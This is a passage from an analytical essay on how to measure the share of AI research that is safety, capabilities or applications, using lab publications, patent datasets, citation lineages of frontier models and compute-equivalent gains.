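Other published breakdowns are less useful here. In ETO's figures for 2017 to 2022, computer vision made up 32% of AI articles, robotics 15% and language processing 11%. Each of these technical areas includes both general methods and applications. A vision paper might introduce an architecture that large developers later adopt, or it might describe a way to count cells on a slide. Studies of AI use across scientific fields, such as the six-discipline study described earlier, measure the fraction of each discipline's papers that use AI. They can show AI spreading through science,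 but not how much AI research is applied, because their denominator is all of the discipline's research.

### What companies publish

Publications from the companies that build frontier models matter most for this question and are the hardest to interpret. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. A language model read only the titles and estimated the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. This separated applications and theory from capabilities, but Finke's analysis then combined the two non-safety categories.

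Finke estimated that safety's share fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and perhaps rose slightly at DeepMind. The decline at Anthropic surprised Finke, who suggested that it might only mean that the product side of the company had started posting more. A simpler explanation is that the scraper missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes many safety posts, as a commenter on Finke's LessWrong version pointed out. The confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, so the ranking of the companies was weakly supported even before accounting for the missing posts.

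In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) searched more thoroughly for papers from the same three companies, but counted only those on safety. On the companies' websites and arXiv, they found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. Of these, 39% were on enhancing human feedback and 24% were on interpretability. None were on controlling AI systems that may be working against their developers.

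So the largest category is the one that most obviously also helps companies sell products. Delaney and colleagues list usefulness among companies' incentives to do safety research.

Strauss and colleagues give counts from which the share of safety papers can be calculated. They list 383 safety papers from companies and 795 from universities, and 2,157 and 6,104 papers under all generative AI research. Their total of 9,439 papers is the sum of all four counts, so the larger two must exclude the safety papers. Safety's share is then 15% for companies and 12% for universities. If the larger counts included the safety papers, the shares would be 18% and 13%. Both shares are several times ETO's figure for all AI research, as expected, because the sample is limited to generative AI and the definition of safety includes reliability. Only 4% of the company papers dealt with high-stakes issues that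 arise once a system is in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, or use in medicine and finance.

The broader ETO tables, which also define safety broadly, give lower shares for companies. Dividing each company's safety articles by its AI articles for 2019 to 2024 gives about 9% for IBM, 7% for Microsoft and Meta, and 3% for Alibaba. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the ten most prolific companies in either table, and Semafor had already noted that OpenAI did not show up as a major contributor in ETO's original study. Publication counts are therefore probably a poor measure of a company's importance to frontier AI, since they rank IBM above OpenAI.

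All these counts can mislead because companies decide what to publish. Suppose a company completes 100 projects in a year, 10 on safety and 90 on capabilities. If it publishes 8 of the safety results and 9 of the capability results, 47% of its published results will be about safety, compared with 10% of its projects. If it stops publishing capability results the next year, the published share will rise to 100%, even though the company's work hasn't changed.

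Commenters on Finke's post thought something like this was happening. One wrote that what matters is the share of work on frontier language models that is about safety, and that companies publish little of that work. Finke had expected successful results to be published after about six months, but the commenter replied that frontier companies rarely share research that improves their best models. DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to its chatbots, which lowers the safety share of its publications.

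Companies hold back safety research too. Delaney and colleagues give commercial and security reasons for this. A safety result that also makes models more capable would help competitors, and attackers can learn from a paper on defenses how to get around them. Sometimes nobody wants to spend the time writing the paper. Secrecy probably still makes safety's share of frontier companies' publications higher than its share of their research, because they have the most reason to withhold their most valuable capability results. For research that serves both safety and capabilities, it is unclear whether secrecy makes the published share too high or too low.

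Staff numbers fit that guess. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimated the safety team's share of all staff at five large AI companies. The estimates ranged from under 1% to under 5%, well below the 15% of company papers that Strauss and colleagues classified as safety and reliability. Part of the gap surely comes from different definitions, and a company's staff also includes salespeople and lawyers who don't publish research.

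### Informal work and unequal papers

Conference counts also give a distorted picture of which safety problems people work on. The LessWrong analysis found only 5 papers on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehavior. *Whose Safety?* found 3, and only 2 on control. Its corpus excluded informal work and the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where new kinds of safety tests may well appear first. A low conference count is therefore poor evidence that a newer area is neglected. Including informal work only partly solves this. Arb Research tried to include early-stage ideas in its review, but concedes that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning things someone could already write a paper about.

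Finke thinks the biggest fault of the company analysis is that it gives a front-page blog post the same weight as an entry in a paper index. Weighting publications by citations is a crude remedy. In ETO's data for 2018 to 2023, the average safety article had 28 citations and the average AI article had 16, so safety's 2% of articles received about 3.5% of the citations. The adjustment is far larger for some publishers. State Grid published slightly more AI articles than Meta, but Meta's averaged 112 citations and State Grid's averaged 10.

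## What can patents show about general AI advances and applications?

Patents are better evidence of where people use AI than of what makes frontier models more capable. An invention generally needs a possible industrial use to qualify for a patent, so carmakers, banks and phone companies that rarely publish at AI conferences still leave a record of their work. But analysts' categories don't separate inventing a general method from using one, and at least one frontier developer, OpenAI, patents very little.

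Analysts often count patent families rather than individual patents. A family groups the filings for one invention across different countries, so an invention filed in ten countries counts once.

### How analysts find AI patents

Examiners label each patent application with codes for its technical features. The American and European patent offices' joint system has around 250,000 codes. To identify AI patents for its 2019 *Technology Trends* report, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, combined several hundred codes from this and other systems with a long list of keywords. It found 339,828 AI patent families published up to early 2018, about 0.6% of all patent families.

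New patent classification codes tend to arrive after the technology they cover. WIPO's *Patent Landscape Report* on generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) notes that the technology had no class of its own. The agency therefore searched with related codes, keywords and about a hundred prompts to an AI search tool. A trained text model then removed false matches, such as patents for 3D printers that use AI somewhere in the process. On a sample, precision was 0.8 and recall was 0.9.

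The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) relies more heavily on text models. Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025), in *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*, applied eight of them to 15.4 million US patents and published applications from 1976 to 2023. Each model detects one component of AI: machine learning, vision, speech, language processing, knowledge processing, planning and control, evolutionary computation, or AI hardware. The team trained the models mainly on near-certain examples found through narrow searches, and on documents far removed from those by citation and classification. These clear cases do little to help a model classify borderline ones, so the team added 1,147 documents that an earlier model had classified with the least certainty and that graduate students had labelled. In July 2026, the office's catalogue entry, USPTO's *The Artificial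 Intelligence Patent Dataset (AIPD) for Academia and Researchers*, still gave 2023 as the last year covered.

Counts of AI patents depend heavily on the method used to identify them. CSET, using codes and keywords, found around 65,000 applications and just over 10,000 patents worldwide for 2020. Pairolero and colleagues point out that the original edition of the USPTO dataset, at the setting that best balances its errors, has nearly 150,000 AI documents for that year from the United States alone.

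The two editions of the USPTO dataset also classify many documents differently. At the standard setting, one or both flagged 2.6 million documents published up to 2020 as AI, but both flagged only 45% of those. Reviewers read 300 documents that only the new edition had flagged and accepted 39% of them as AI. If that rate holds for all 1.1 million such documents, about 680,000 of the 2.3 million that the new edition flagged are false positives. The new edition still did better than the old one on most components in a small direct comparison. Patent examiners also made many errors, with a precision of 35% and a recall of 82% on a random sample.

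For anyone who only wants a total, the errors matter less if they cancel out. The true positives are the same documents whichever way one counts them, so

true number × recall = flagged number × precision.

A count is therefore right when precision equals recall, even if many individual labels are wrong. WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) gives 37,808 generative-AI families for 2025. If the precision of .8 and recall of .9 still apply, the true number would be about 33,600. Pairolero and colleagues suggest that users of the USPTO data raise the model score required to count a document as AI from 50% to about 86%, which would bring the total closer to the true number.

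### Is a "technique" a general advance?

WIPO's 2019 report sorts AI patents in three ways. *AI techniques* are methods of computation, such as machine learning. *Functional applications* are jobs that AI performs, such as recognizing speech. *Application fields* are the industries or disciplines that use AI. One patent can belong to all three, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The report predates the boom in language models, but WIPO's online index of AI patents uses the same categories.

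| Category | Examples | Families | Share of AI families | Families in this category alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI techniques | Machine learning, fuzzy logic, expert systems | 150,637 | 44% | 22,699 |
| Functional applications | Computer vision, speech, robotics | 256,456 | 75% | 66,044 |
| Application fields | Transportation, medicine, banking | About 210,000 | 62% | 15,959 |

Treating the techniques row as general advances and the other two as applications probably gives an unreliable estimate. General advances would make up 44% of AI patents, or 7% if only the patents that name a technique and nothing else count. That range is wide, and the true share of patents that improved a frontier model could be lower than both figures.

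One problem is that WIPO's technique category covers patents that use a technique as well as those that develop one. A patent on predicting equipment failures with a standard neural network would qualify. WIPO reports that State Grid, the Chinese electric utility, increased its AI filings by 70% a year from 2013 to 2016, particularly in two families of machine-learning techniques. Most of those inventions were presumably meant for running a power grid. The category also includes fuzzy logic and expert systems, although today's frontier models aren't based on either. Each still had between 1,500 and 2,000 new filings a year in 2015 and 2016.

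The technique category can also miss general advances. Suppose a company patents a better design for language models and describes it through its effect on translation. The patent would count as a functional application, and only as that if the text named no listed technique. Counting only patents that name a technique but no application would miss even more general advances, because a careful applicant will usually list some uses.

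Comparing patents with papers is a fairer use of the category. By mid-2018, 64% of AI papers and 44% of patent families named a technique, while 47% of papers and 75% of patent families named a functional application. Patents therefore lean more towards applications than papers do. WIPO also found that the ratio of AI papers to patent families fell from eight to one in 2010 to about three to one by 2016. It took this as a sign of a shift from theory to commercial use, but the ratio would also fall if companies became more willing to file patents.

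The generative-AI reports instead sort patents by type of model, which gets closer to frontier systems. WIPO counted about 14,100 patent families on large language models in 2025, up from 881 in 2023. These were about 3% of the more than 435,000 AI families published in 2025. But the label covers any patent that builds on a language model, and WIPO notes that some generative-AI patents describe a use without specifying the model.

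The USPTO's components have no separate class for fields of use. Of these components, AI hardware has perhaps the clearest link to frontier models, since better chips make larger training runs affordable. It is also the only component on which the new edition did worse than the old one in the direct comparison, with 28% precision and 42% recall on the 30 disputed documents.

### The generality index

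Innovation economists have a measure of how widely later inventors draw on a patent, based on the patents that cite it:

G = 1 − Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is the share of the patent's later citations that come from technology class *i*. If half the citations come from one class, 30% from another and 20% from a third, then G = 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. If they all come from one class, G = 0. If they are spread evenly over *n* classes, G = 1 − 1/*n*, so G approaches 1 only when the citations come from many classes.

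The index is unreliable for patents with few citations. A patent with a single citation always scores 0. If each citation in the example came independently from the three classes with those probabilities, a patent with *N* citations would score 0.62 × (*N* − 1)/*N* on average, or 0.31 for two citations. Multiplying the score by *N*/(*N* − 1) corrects the average but doesn't remove the noise. Without the correction, new patents will look more specialized than old ones simply because fewer people have had time to cite them.

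G also depends on how finely the patent office divides technology. Merging the example's two smaller classes would lower G to 0.5. This matters for AI because the classification system gained most of its current subdivisions for neural-network designs only in 2023.

Even when measured well, G shows how widely the later inventions citing a patent are spread across industries, which is different from how much the patent contributes to frontier models. A patent on detecting faces in camera images might be cited by patents on phones, cars, door locks and shop displays, and so score very high, without helping any language model to reason or write code. A patent on a more efficient way to train large models might be cited only by other neural-network patents in a single class, and would then score 0 even if every frontier company used the method. A citation doesn't prove use in either case, because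 applicants and examiners also cite earlier work to mark out what is new.

### Following papers into patents

Patents also cite scientific papers, so an analyst can look for applications of research directly instead of guessing at them from an abstract. Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* for papers from 1990 to 2020 at CVPR, the leading conference on computer vision. They used an existing set of links between papers and patents, with a precision above 99% and a recall of 78%, which yielded more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents citing them. They then searched the patents for words that indicate surveillance.

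Surveillance patents cited 50% of the 664 papers from the 1990s that had been cited by any patent, and 79% of the 2,327 such papers from the 2010s. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents therefore rose more than fivefold, from about 330 to about 1,840. In most institutions, countries and subfields with enough papers cited by patents, the majority of those papers led to surveillance patents, so the pattern did not come from a few specialized laboratories.

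Patents can reveal applications that a topic classifier would miss. Kalluri and colleagues closely read 100 papers and 100 patents, and found papers that didn't mention data on people but led to patents for monitoring people. One paper described a better way to classify objects, and only tiny print in a figure showed that the objects included "person" and "person sitting". A classifier using only the abstract would presumably have put the paper among general vision methods.

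The 79% figure excludes papers that no patent cites, so it isn't the share of all computer-vision research that ends up in surveillance. A paper also counts toward it if just one of the patents citing it is a surveillance patent, and roughly half of all the patents in the study were. If each citing patent had an independent 50% chance of being a surveillance patent, the chance of a paper counting would rise from 50% with one citing patent to 88% with three. Differences between decades may therefore partly reflect how many patents cite a typical paper.

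The definition of surveillance is also broad, and covers collecting data that someone could connect to a person. CSET studied a narrower category, algorithms such as facial recognition that someone could use to surveil individuals or groups, and stressed that many of their uses are benign, like tagging friends in photos. Still, the basic procedure would work for other applications. An analyst could replace the surveillance words with medical ones and learn which general vision papers had contributed to medical inventions, even if their authors had not foreseen that use.

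### What patents leave out

Companies can keep frontier methods secret, which is the most serious gap in patent data. According to WIPO, OpenAI had 35 patent filings worldwide in late 2025. They cover product features such as code generation, image generation and text editing rather than the design of the underlying models, and WIPO infers that the company relies mainly on trade secrets and speed. From 2014 to 2025, the insurer Ping An had 2,240 generative-AI patent families and State Grid had 1,144, both more than Google's parent company, Alphabet, with 1,083. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the 25 largest owners or among ETO's most prolific publishers.

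Patent counts also miss methods that companies publish without filing for a patent, which may include training methods that change how the whole field works. An invention has to be new to qualify for a patent, and publishing it first usually makes it ineligible, although some countries allow a grace period.

Patents also appear late. Offices normally publish an application 18 months after its first filing, so the USPTO dataset, which ends in 2023, should contain few applications first filed after mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out that November. Counts of granted patents lag further because examination takes time. The USPTO (2026) put the average wait for an examiner's first response at 22.2 months in February 2026. A method could easily become standard in frontier models and then obsolete before its patent is granted.

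National policy and company strategy also affect patent counts. Inventors in China accounted for over 43,000 of the roughly 56,000 generative-AI patent families published in 2024 and 2025. In WIPO's earlier data, owners later sought protection abroad for only 4% of AI inventions first filed in China, compared with 32% for the United States and 40% for Japan. A common way to screen for commercial value is to count only families published in at least two jurisdictions. This would cut the 2025 generative-AI total from 37,808 to 3,297, but would also exclude recent inventions whose owners haven't yet filed abroad. A single company can distort a national trend. SoftBank published nearly 3,000 families, almost all in 2025, when Japan's total was 3,835.

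MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026* reports that the US patent office pushed in 2025 to make it harder for examiners to reject AI applications as ineligible. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points to a September 2025 ruling, *Ex parte Desjardins*, in which the office's director joined a panel that set aside an earlier rejection. American AI grants could now rise without any increase in invention. They had fallen to about 7% below their 2023 level, according to IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026), even as the worldwide total for 2025 reached 107,279, up 83% in three years.

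Safety research is hard to identify in these datasets because safety is not one of the USPTO's eight components and has no field in WIPO's 2019 scheme. WIPO's closest field is "security", which covers surveillance, authentication, cryptography, cybersecurity and privacy. These are mostly ways of using AI to protect something else, and surveillance may even be a harm that safety researchers want to prevent. A patent on stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions would probably be classified under machine learning or language processing, so anyone who treats techniques as general advances could count it as capability research.

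Counting safety patents would require a purpose-built classifier. Searching for the word "safety" alone would return many inventions for cars and aircraft, since transportation accounts for 15% of AI patents in WIPO's 2019 data. Even a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly add more than 4,000 patents to the 2025 count.

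## Can citations trace which research ends up in frontier models?

Citations can identify much of the published research that went into a model if its developers release a detailed report. They are weaker evidence of how much each paper contributed, and they reveal little about closed models. Still, they are better evidence of a paper's effect than its abstract is, because they depend on what later researchers did with the paper.

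A frontier model's citation lineage is the chain of earlier works behind it. To reconstruct it, an analyst starts with the model's technical report, collects the works it cites, then the works those cite, and so on. The analyst then weights each work by how much the report seems to depend on it. Kalluri and colleagues traced citations in the other direction, from computer vision papers forward to the patents that cited them.

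### Three ways to use citation links

The simplest approach is direct citation, which links two papers when one cites the other. Eugene Garfield and colleagues tried it in 1964 on the discovery of DNA's structure and compared the resulting network with a written history of the subject.

Co-citation links two papers when a later paper cites both, and the link gets stronger as more papers cite both. Groups of strongly linked papers are called co-citation clusters. Henry Small and Irina Marshakova each proposed the measure in 1973. It is good at finding papers that researchers think of together, but the links have no direction. Papers on two rival methods that researchers often compare would be strongly co-cited even if neither method built on the other.

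Main path analysis, which Hummon and Doreian introduced in 1989, looks for the most important route through a network of direct citations. *Understanding Main Path Analysis* (Price and Evans, 2025) describes a popular version that scores each link by how many paths from the oldest work to the newest cross it. This score is the number of ways to reach the link from the start, multiplied by the number of ways to get from the link to the end. The main path is the route whose links have the highest total score.

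### A six-paper example

Suppose paper C cites papers A and B. Paper D cites C, paper E cites both B and C, and the frontier report F cites D and E. Five paths lead from A or B to F:

- A → C → D → F
- A → C → E → F
- B → C → D → F
- B → C → E → F
- B → E → F

Four paths pass through C and three begin at B. An analyst could weight each ancestor by its share of the paths. Another option is to give F one unit of credit and split each paper's credit equally among the works it cites. D and E then get a half each. D passes its half to C, while E passes a quarter each to B and C. C then divides its three quarters equally between A and B.

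| Paper | Paths through it | Share of paths | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 40% | 37.5% |
| B | 3 | 60% | 62.5% |
| C | 4 | 80% | 75% |
| D | 2 | 40% | 50% |
| E | 3 | 60% | 50% |

In the main path calculation, the link from E to F scores 3, the link from B to E scores 1, and the other links score 2. The routes A–C–E–F and B–C–E–F tie at 7 points. However, Price and Evans work with networks that have a single starting point. Adding an artificial starting point before A and B gives the route through B 10 points and the route through A 9, so A drops off the main path because of a technical convention.

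If B was published as safety research, a topic classifier will count it as safety, even though B is the larger of F's two original sources in the lineage. The two results are consistent because the topic label describes what B is about and the lineage describes who built on it.

B's 60% doesn't mean that F would have been 60% worse without it. C's authors might have had B's idea themselves a month later. The weights also depend on publishing habits. If D's authors had split their work into two papers, each citing C and each cited by F, there would be seven paths, six of them through C. C's share would rise from 80% to 86% without any additional research.

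Price and Evans have broader doubts about main path analysis. They write that nobody can prove it captures how innovations develop, and that the published successes are hard to interpret because failures are less likely to get published. In over twenty networks built from real data, they found that it had no advantage over looking for the routes with the most links. They would also keep every paper on any longest route instead of picking a single route, because many papers off the main path are about as important as those on it. In the example, that means keeping all six papers, including D, which the main path leaves out. This seems clearly better for classifying research, since a funder wants to know about all the substantial ancestors.

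### Maps of safety research

Researchers have used citation networks to study safety research, though without connecting it to frontier models. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), Toner and Acharya looked for safety topics on CSET's map of citation clusters. They began with 42 clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5% used terms such as "adversarial example" or "reward learning". They cut the list to 13 by reading titles, then judged a random sample of papers from each remaining cluster. Dropping clusters in which fewer than 40% of the sampled papers seemed relevant left eight, with 15,197 papers.

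| Area | Clusters | Papers | Estimated share relevant, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79–96% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79–86% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 62–81% (56–68% in the appendix) |

Robustness was the most coherent area, and most of it concerned adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. The clusters for reward learning, in which a system infers what people want instead of receiving a fixed goal, matched their area less closely. They were largely robotics research, and Toner and Acharya thought much of the work aimed to make robots more responsive to their users. The three most-cited works dated from 2000, 2004 and 2009.

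They also warn that reward-learning papers using deep reinforcement learning might be placed in a cluster about ordinary reinforcement learning, which they would not count as safety. This is a serious gap for tracing frontier models, because the paper usually credited with preference learning for modern systems used deep reinforcement learning. A set of "reward learning" clusters could miss that paper, the most important precursor, while including a lot of robotics research that no chatbot builds on.

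The clusters also change as new papers cite old ones. CSET overhauled its map before the brief came out, and the eight clusters no longer existed in their original form, although each had a fairly similar successor.

Roytburg and Miller built another network from shared authorship instead of citations. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, they collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then linked authors who had written together and papers that had authors in common. About 83% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields.

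Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship because they consider citations a noisy and imperfect signal of how researchers receive each other's ideas. Co-authorship suits a study of who works with whom. But they did not test whether any of these papers contributed to a frontier model, and they couldn't have done so with their network, because two papers by the same author may have no ideas in common.

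### Working back from real models

The studies that come closest to tracing the lineage of frontier models list the methods used in particular models and find the paper behind each one. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) did this in *Who is leading in AI?*, an Epoch AI study of the ten largest publicly documented language models as of June 2023. They drew up a list of methods from a survey of the field, then searched the citation trees of the survey and the model reports to credit each method to the earliest paper that introduced it.

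Twenty-six of the methods had an author at a company and appeared in at least one of the ten models. Google, not counting DeepMind, originated 14, OpenAI five and Meta three. Cottier and colleagues also weighted the methods by the number of models that used them, which gave 55 adoptions for Google's, 19 for OpenAI's and 13 for Meta's. The two measures agree closely, but whether giving a model worked examples in its prompt counts as an innovation is a judgment call, and if it doesn't, Meta ranks above OpenAI. The study was about companies, so it left out methods from purely academic teams, such as the widely used Adam optimizer.

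One of the 26 is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Cottier and colleagues trace to Christiano and colleagues' *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, first released in 2017. Toner and Acharya classify learning from human feedback under reward learning, one of their safety areas. The method is a real counterpart to paper B because it is safety research by topic and also contributed to some of the largest models of its time.

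Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied more recent models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, both leading open models when they came out. Barnett read the reports on these models and three predecessors, and listed 36 pretraining methods that the developers had used, regardless of how often each method was cited. Seven came from academic teams and the rest from industry.

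Some of the origins would mislead a topic classifier. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, first appeared in a paper on machine translation. So did byte-pair encoding, which breaks text into the pieces a model reads. A technique for using graphics chips efficiently comes from a 2014 paper about a compiler for combustion chemistry, which the classifier might not count as AI research.

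None of the 36 methods looks like safety research, but this is weak evidence about safety's contribution because Barnett covered only pretraining, and developers apply preference learning afterwards. An analyst could make safety work appear to contribute to capabilities, or not, largely by choosing which stages of training to include.

Experts can also judge for themselves which earlier papers led to frontier models. *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (Jawwadh, November 2026) lists 22 landmark publications from 1997 to 2026. Jawwadh alone chose them, without computing anything from citations, for their influence on architectures and algorithms, scaling laws and benchmarks, security and alignment, and later tools and projects.

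Seven of the 22 papers introduced a method on Cottier and colleagues' list. Only two are sources in Barnett's catalog: the Transformer paper and DeepMind's 2022 paper on how to divide compute between model size and data. The catalog's narrow scope explains part of the gap, but Jawwadh was also asking a different question. The 22 include work on an older network design that the Transformer replaced, and several papers that exposed safety failures. They are an informed history of the field's turning points, so a paper's inclusion isn't evidence that current models use it.

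Lineages can also trace data and models. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced them by hand for 15 model families. They recorded 2,778 dependencies among 1,161 datasets, benchmarks, models, websites and online services, some of them nine steps back. They left out the reuse of architectures, so the maps mostly don't follow research ideas.

The maps do show why tracing back one step isn't enough. The developers of OLMo 3, an open model, avoided building directly on Llama models because of the license. But one of their training stages used prompts from a dataset that drew on a second dataset, whose prompts Llama 3.1 had rewritten. Barnett and Cottier and colleagues mostly stop at the paper that introduced each method, so their lists would miss similar indirect links between pieces of research.

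Going back further creates a different problem, because every method builds on earlier ones. Cottier and colleagues left out weight decay, a standard way to keep a model from overfitting, because they could trace it back to a 1943 paper. An analyst has to decide how far back to go, and stopping sooner gives more credit to whoever made an old idea work in a language model.

### Where citation and use come apart

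Authors cite papers for many reasons besides having used them, such as to acknowledge a colleague, show that a problem matters or satisfy a reviewer. Suppose E cites B only as a courtesy. Without that link, A and B each begin two of the four remaining paths, so B no longer leads. If C also cites B only as a courtesy, B contributed nothing to F, even though it begins 60% of the paths in the uncorrected network. None of these studies measured how common courtesy citations are.

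The same error can occur when a team finds a similar paper after finishing its work and adds a citation, because the link will look like influence. Citations can also come late because people take years to find a use for a method. The combustion paper came out ten years before the DeepSeek-V3 report. A lineage will therefore undervalue recent research, which matters most to people deciding what to fund or slow.

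Developers use other methods without citing them. Cottier and colleagues excluded the practice of restarting training from a saved checkpoint when the loss suddenly jumps, because they suspected that many developers used it without reporting it. Barnett's catalog lists RMSNorm, which keeps the numbers inside a network at a stable scale, for Llama 3 but omits it for DeepSeek-V3, which also uses it. Standard components are especially easy to miss because developers see no need to explain them.

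For open models, code can fill some of these gaps. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined language-model architectures in a widely used code library. Of the 48 added in 2025, 39 took at least two of their three core blocks from another model's code. Llama was the largest source, with 80 of the 288 borrowed blocks across the library. But around 2024, developers began writing the library's new models as edits of old ones, which accounts for some of the increase in borrowing. Türkoğlu cautions that the figures measure code reuse, not influence on design.

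Independent rediscovery makes it hard to assign credit. Small and Marshakova are an example, since citations leading to one needn't pass through the other. Cottier and colleagues had trouble deciding which paper to credit for pre-normalization, a change to where a Transformer rescales its numbers. The survey credited one paper, while the paper on Nvidia's Megatron-LM model cited two others. Cottier and colleagues found no explicit mention of the technique in one of those two, and the other referred to earlier work on a different kind of network. They chose the survey's candidate but advise "particular caution" with these results as a whole.

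Developers also tend to cite their own organizations. Five of the 17 methods that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek, and Barnett thinks this probably overstates the Chinese share.

The most serious problem is that the leading companies no longer disclose enough. Cottier and colleagues had to leave out GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, three of the largest models of the time, because too little information about their methods was public. Hong and colleagues could document 681 items in the ancestry of OLMo 3, but only 38 for GPT-4 and 56 for Anthropic's Claude 4, because the companies behind those two disclosed less, not because the models are simpler. Developers of open models also withhold a lot. Türkoğlu found that only one of 40 reports on open models gave the mixture of training data, the amount of data and the compute.

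The available lineages mostly describe open models. They are a reasonable guide to closed models if all developers build on roughly the same published methods. That is plausible for older components like the Transformer, but less plausible for whatever currently gives one company an edge over another. If a company keeps a method secret, there is also no paper to cite for it.

Even a method that developers cite and use may not have helped. In Türkoğlu's 40 reports, developers claimed a new architecture or training method 73 times and backed 19 of those claims with a controlled comparison, in which only the new part changed. (Language models coded the reports, and no human has checked the results.) Türkoğlu also cites Narang and colleagues, who tested many proposed changes to the Transformer in one shared implementation and found that most did not improve performance. Counting adoptions would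 give a change that didn't help the same weight as one that halved the cost of training, so weighting ancestors by their benefit requires measurements of efficiency gains.

### Sorting citations by purpose

Software that reads the text around a citation can remove some of these errors. In 2019, Cohan and colleagues built a classifier that sorts citations into three types: background, use of a method, and comparison of results. An analyst could run something like it on the six-paper network and keep only the links classified as use of a method. If it labeled E's citation of B as background, the analyst would drop that link before counting paths.

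*How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses more specific labels for the 573,126 links in its network of 32,559 papers on language processing, machine learning and vision. The labels include extending a method, addressing a limitation the earlier authors admitted, carrying out future work they proposed, and disputing a claim. Three annotators checked 300 links, and their majority vote supported the label for 79.9% of them.

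That is useful for a single link but less useful for a lineage, because errors accumulate. If each label had an independent 80% chance of being right, all three labels on a three-link path would be right about half the time.

The links are also less reliable than citations. About 22% rest only on the similarity of two abstracts and the gap between publication dates. For the rest, software extracted a claim from a paper, checked that the surrounding text supported it, and extended the link to papers with similar content. Muntakim and colleagues' network may therefore connect two papers when neither team had read the other's work. It could suggest where to look for influence, but it shouldn't replace the reference lists.

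Purpose labels would help most in the middle of a lineage, where there are too many links for anyone to read. The labels depend on what authors wrote, so a polite claim to "build on" earlier work could still be labeled as real use, and they can't recover a citation that nobody made. Close to the model report, people can check the links themselves. Barnett's two models needed only 36 entries, so a small team could read every source and ask the developers which ones had mattered.

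## Can a research result be classified by its measured effect on capabilities?

Researchers can measure the effect of a new training method by training models with and without it. This is more direct than inferring the effect from a topic label, a patent or a citation, but the result depends on the size of the models, the baseline and the measure of capability. Safety results are harder to classify because many safety tests mostly track general capabilities, so a better score may only mean that the model became more capable.

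### Compute-equivalent gain

The usual unit for an advance in method is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement that the method gives. If the old method needs 200 units of compute to reach some level of performance and the new one needs 100, the gain is 2×. Davidson and colleagues introduced the unit in 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, turned it from a single number into a function of compute, f(C):

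old method with compute C = new method with compute C / f(C)

The equals sign here means "performs as well as".

To estimate the gain, an experimenter trains a model and records its loss on text held back from training. Loss measures prediction error as the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 50% contributes 0.69 and a probability of 25% contributes 1.39. The experimenter then trains again with one method removed (an ablation) or added. Each run gives a curve of loss against compute, and the gain is the ratio of the compute the two runs need to reach the same loss. The gap in loss at equal compute is easier to read off, but it is harder to interpret because the curves flatten. A fall of 0.1 might take 20% more compute early in the curve and three times the compute later.

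If a developer adopts three methods with gains of 2×, 1.5× and 1.2×, and they don't interfere with one another, the combined gain is 3.6×. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, so the credit can be divided: log 2 is 54% of log 3.6, log 1.5 is 32% and log 1.2 is 14%. If credit were divided by compute saved, the shares would depend on the order of adoption. A model that once needed 3.6 units of compute now needs 1, a saving of 2.6. The 2× method accounts for 1.8 of those units (69%) if it was adopted first, but 1 unit (38%) if it was adopted last.

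In practice, methods interfere with each other. When Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of improvements one at a time on a small model, the individual gains multiplied to 21.7×, but the combined improvements gave only 7.9×. Presumably some of the methods fix the same weakness.

Credit then depends on the order of the methods again, even with logarithms. One remedy is the Shapley value, which averages a method's contribution over every possible order. Suppose method X gives 2× alone, method Y gives 1.5× alone, and the pair gives 2.4× instead of 3×. X contributes a factor of 2 if it comes first and 1.6 if it comes second. Averaging these on the log scale gives X 66% of the credit and Y 34%. The drawback is that this requires a result for every combination of methods, which means 8 results for three methods and 1,024 for ten.

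In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) applied Shapley values to a statistical model of published results, so they needed no new training runs. They divided innovations into those that make better use of compute and those that make better use of data. The first group explained four to eleven times as much of the variation in performance as the second. A funder can use this result to compare kinds of progress, but not to decide which papers to credit.

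### Which innovations mattered most

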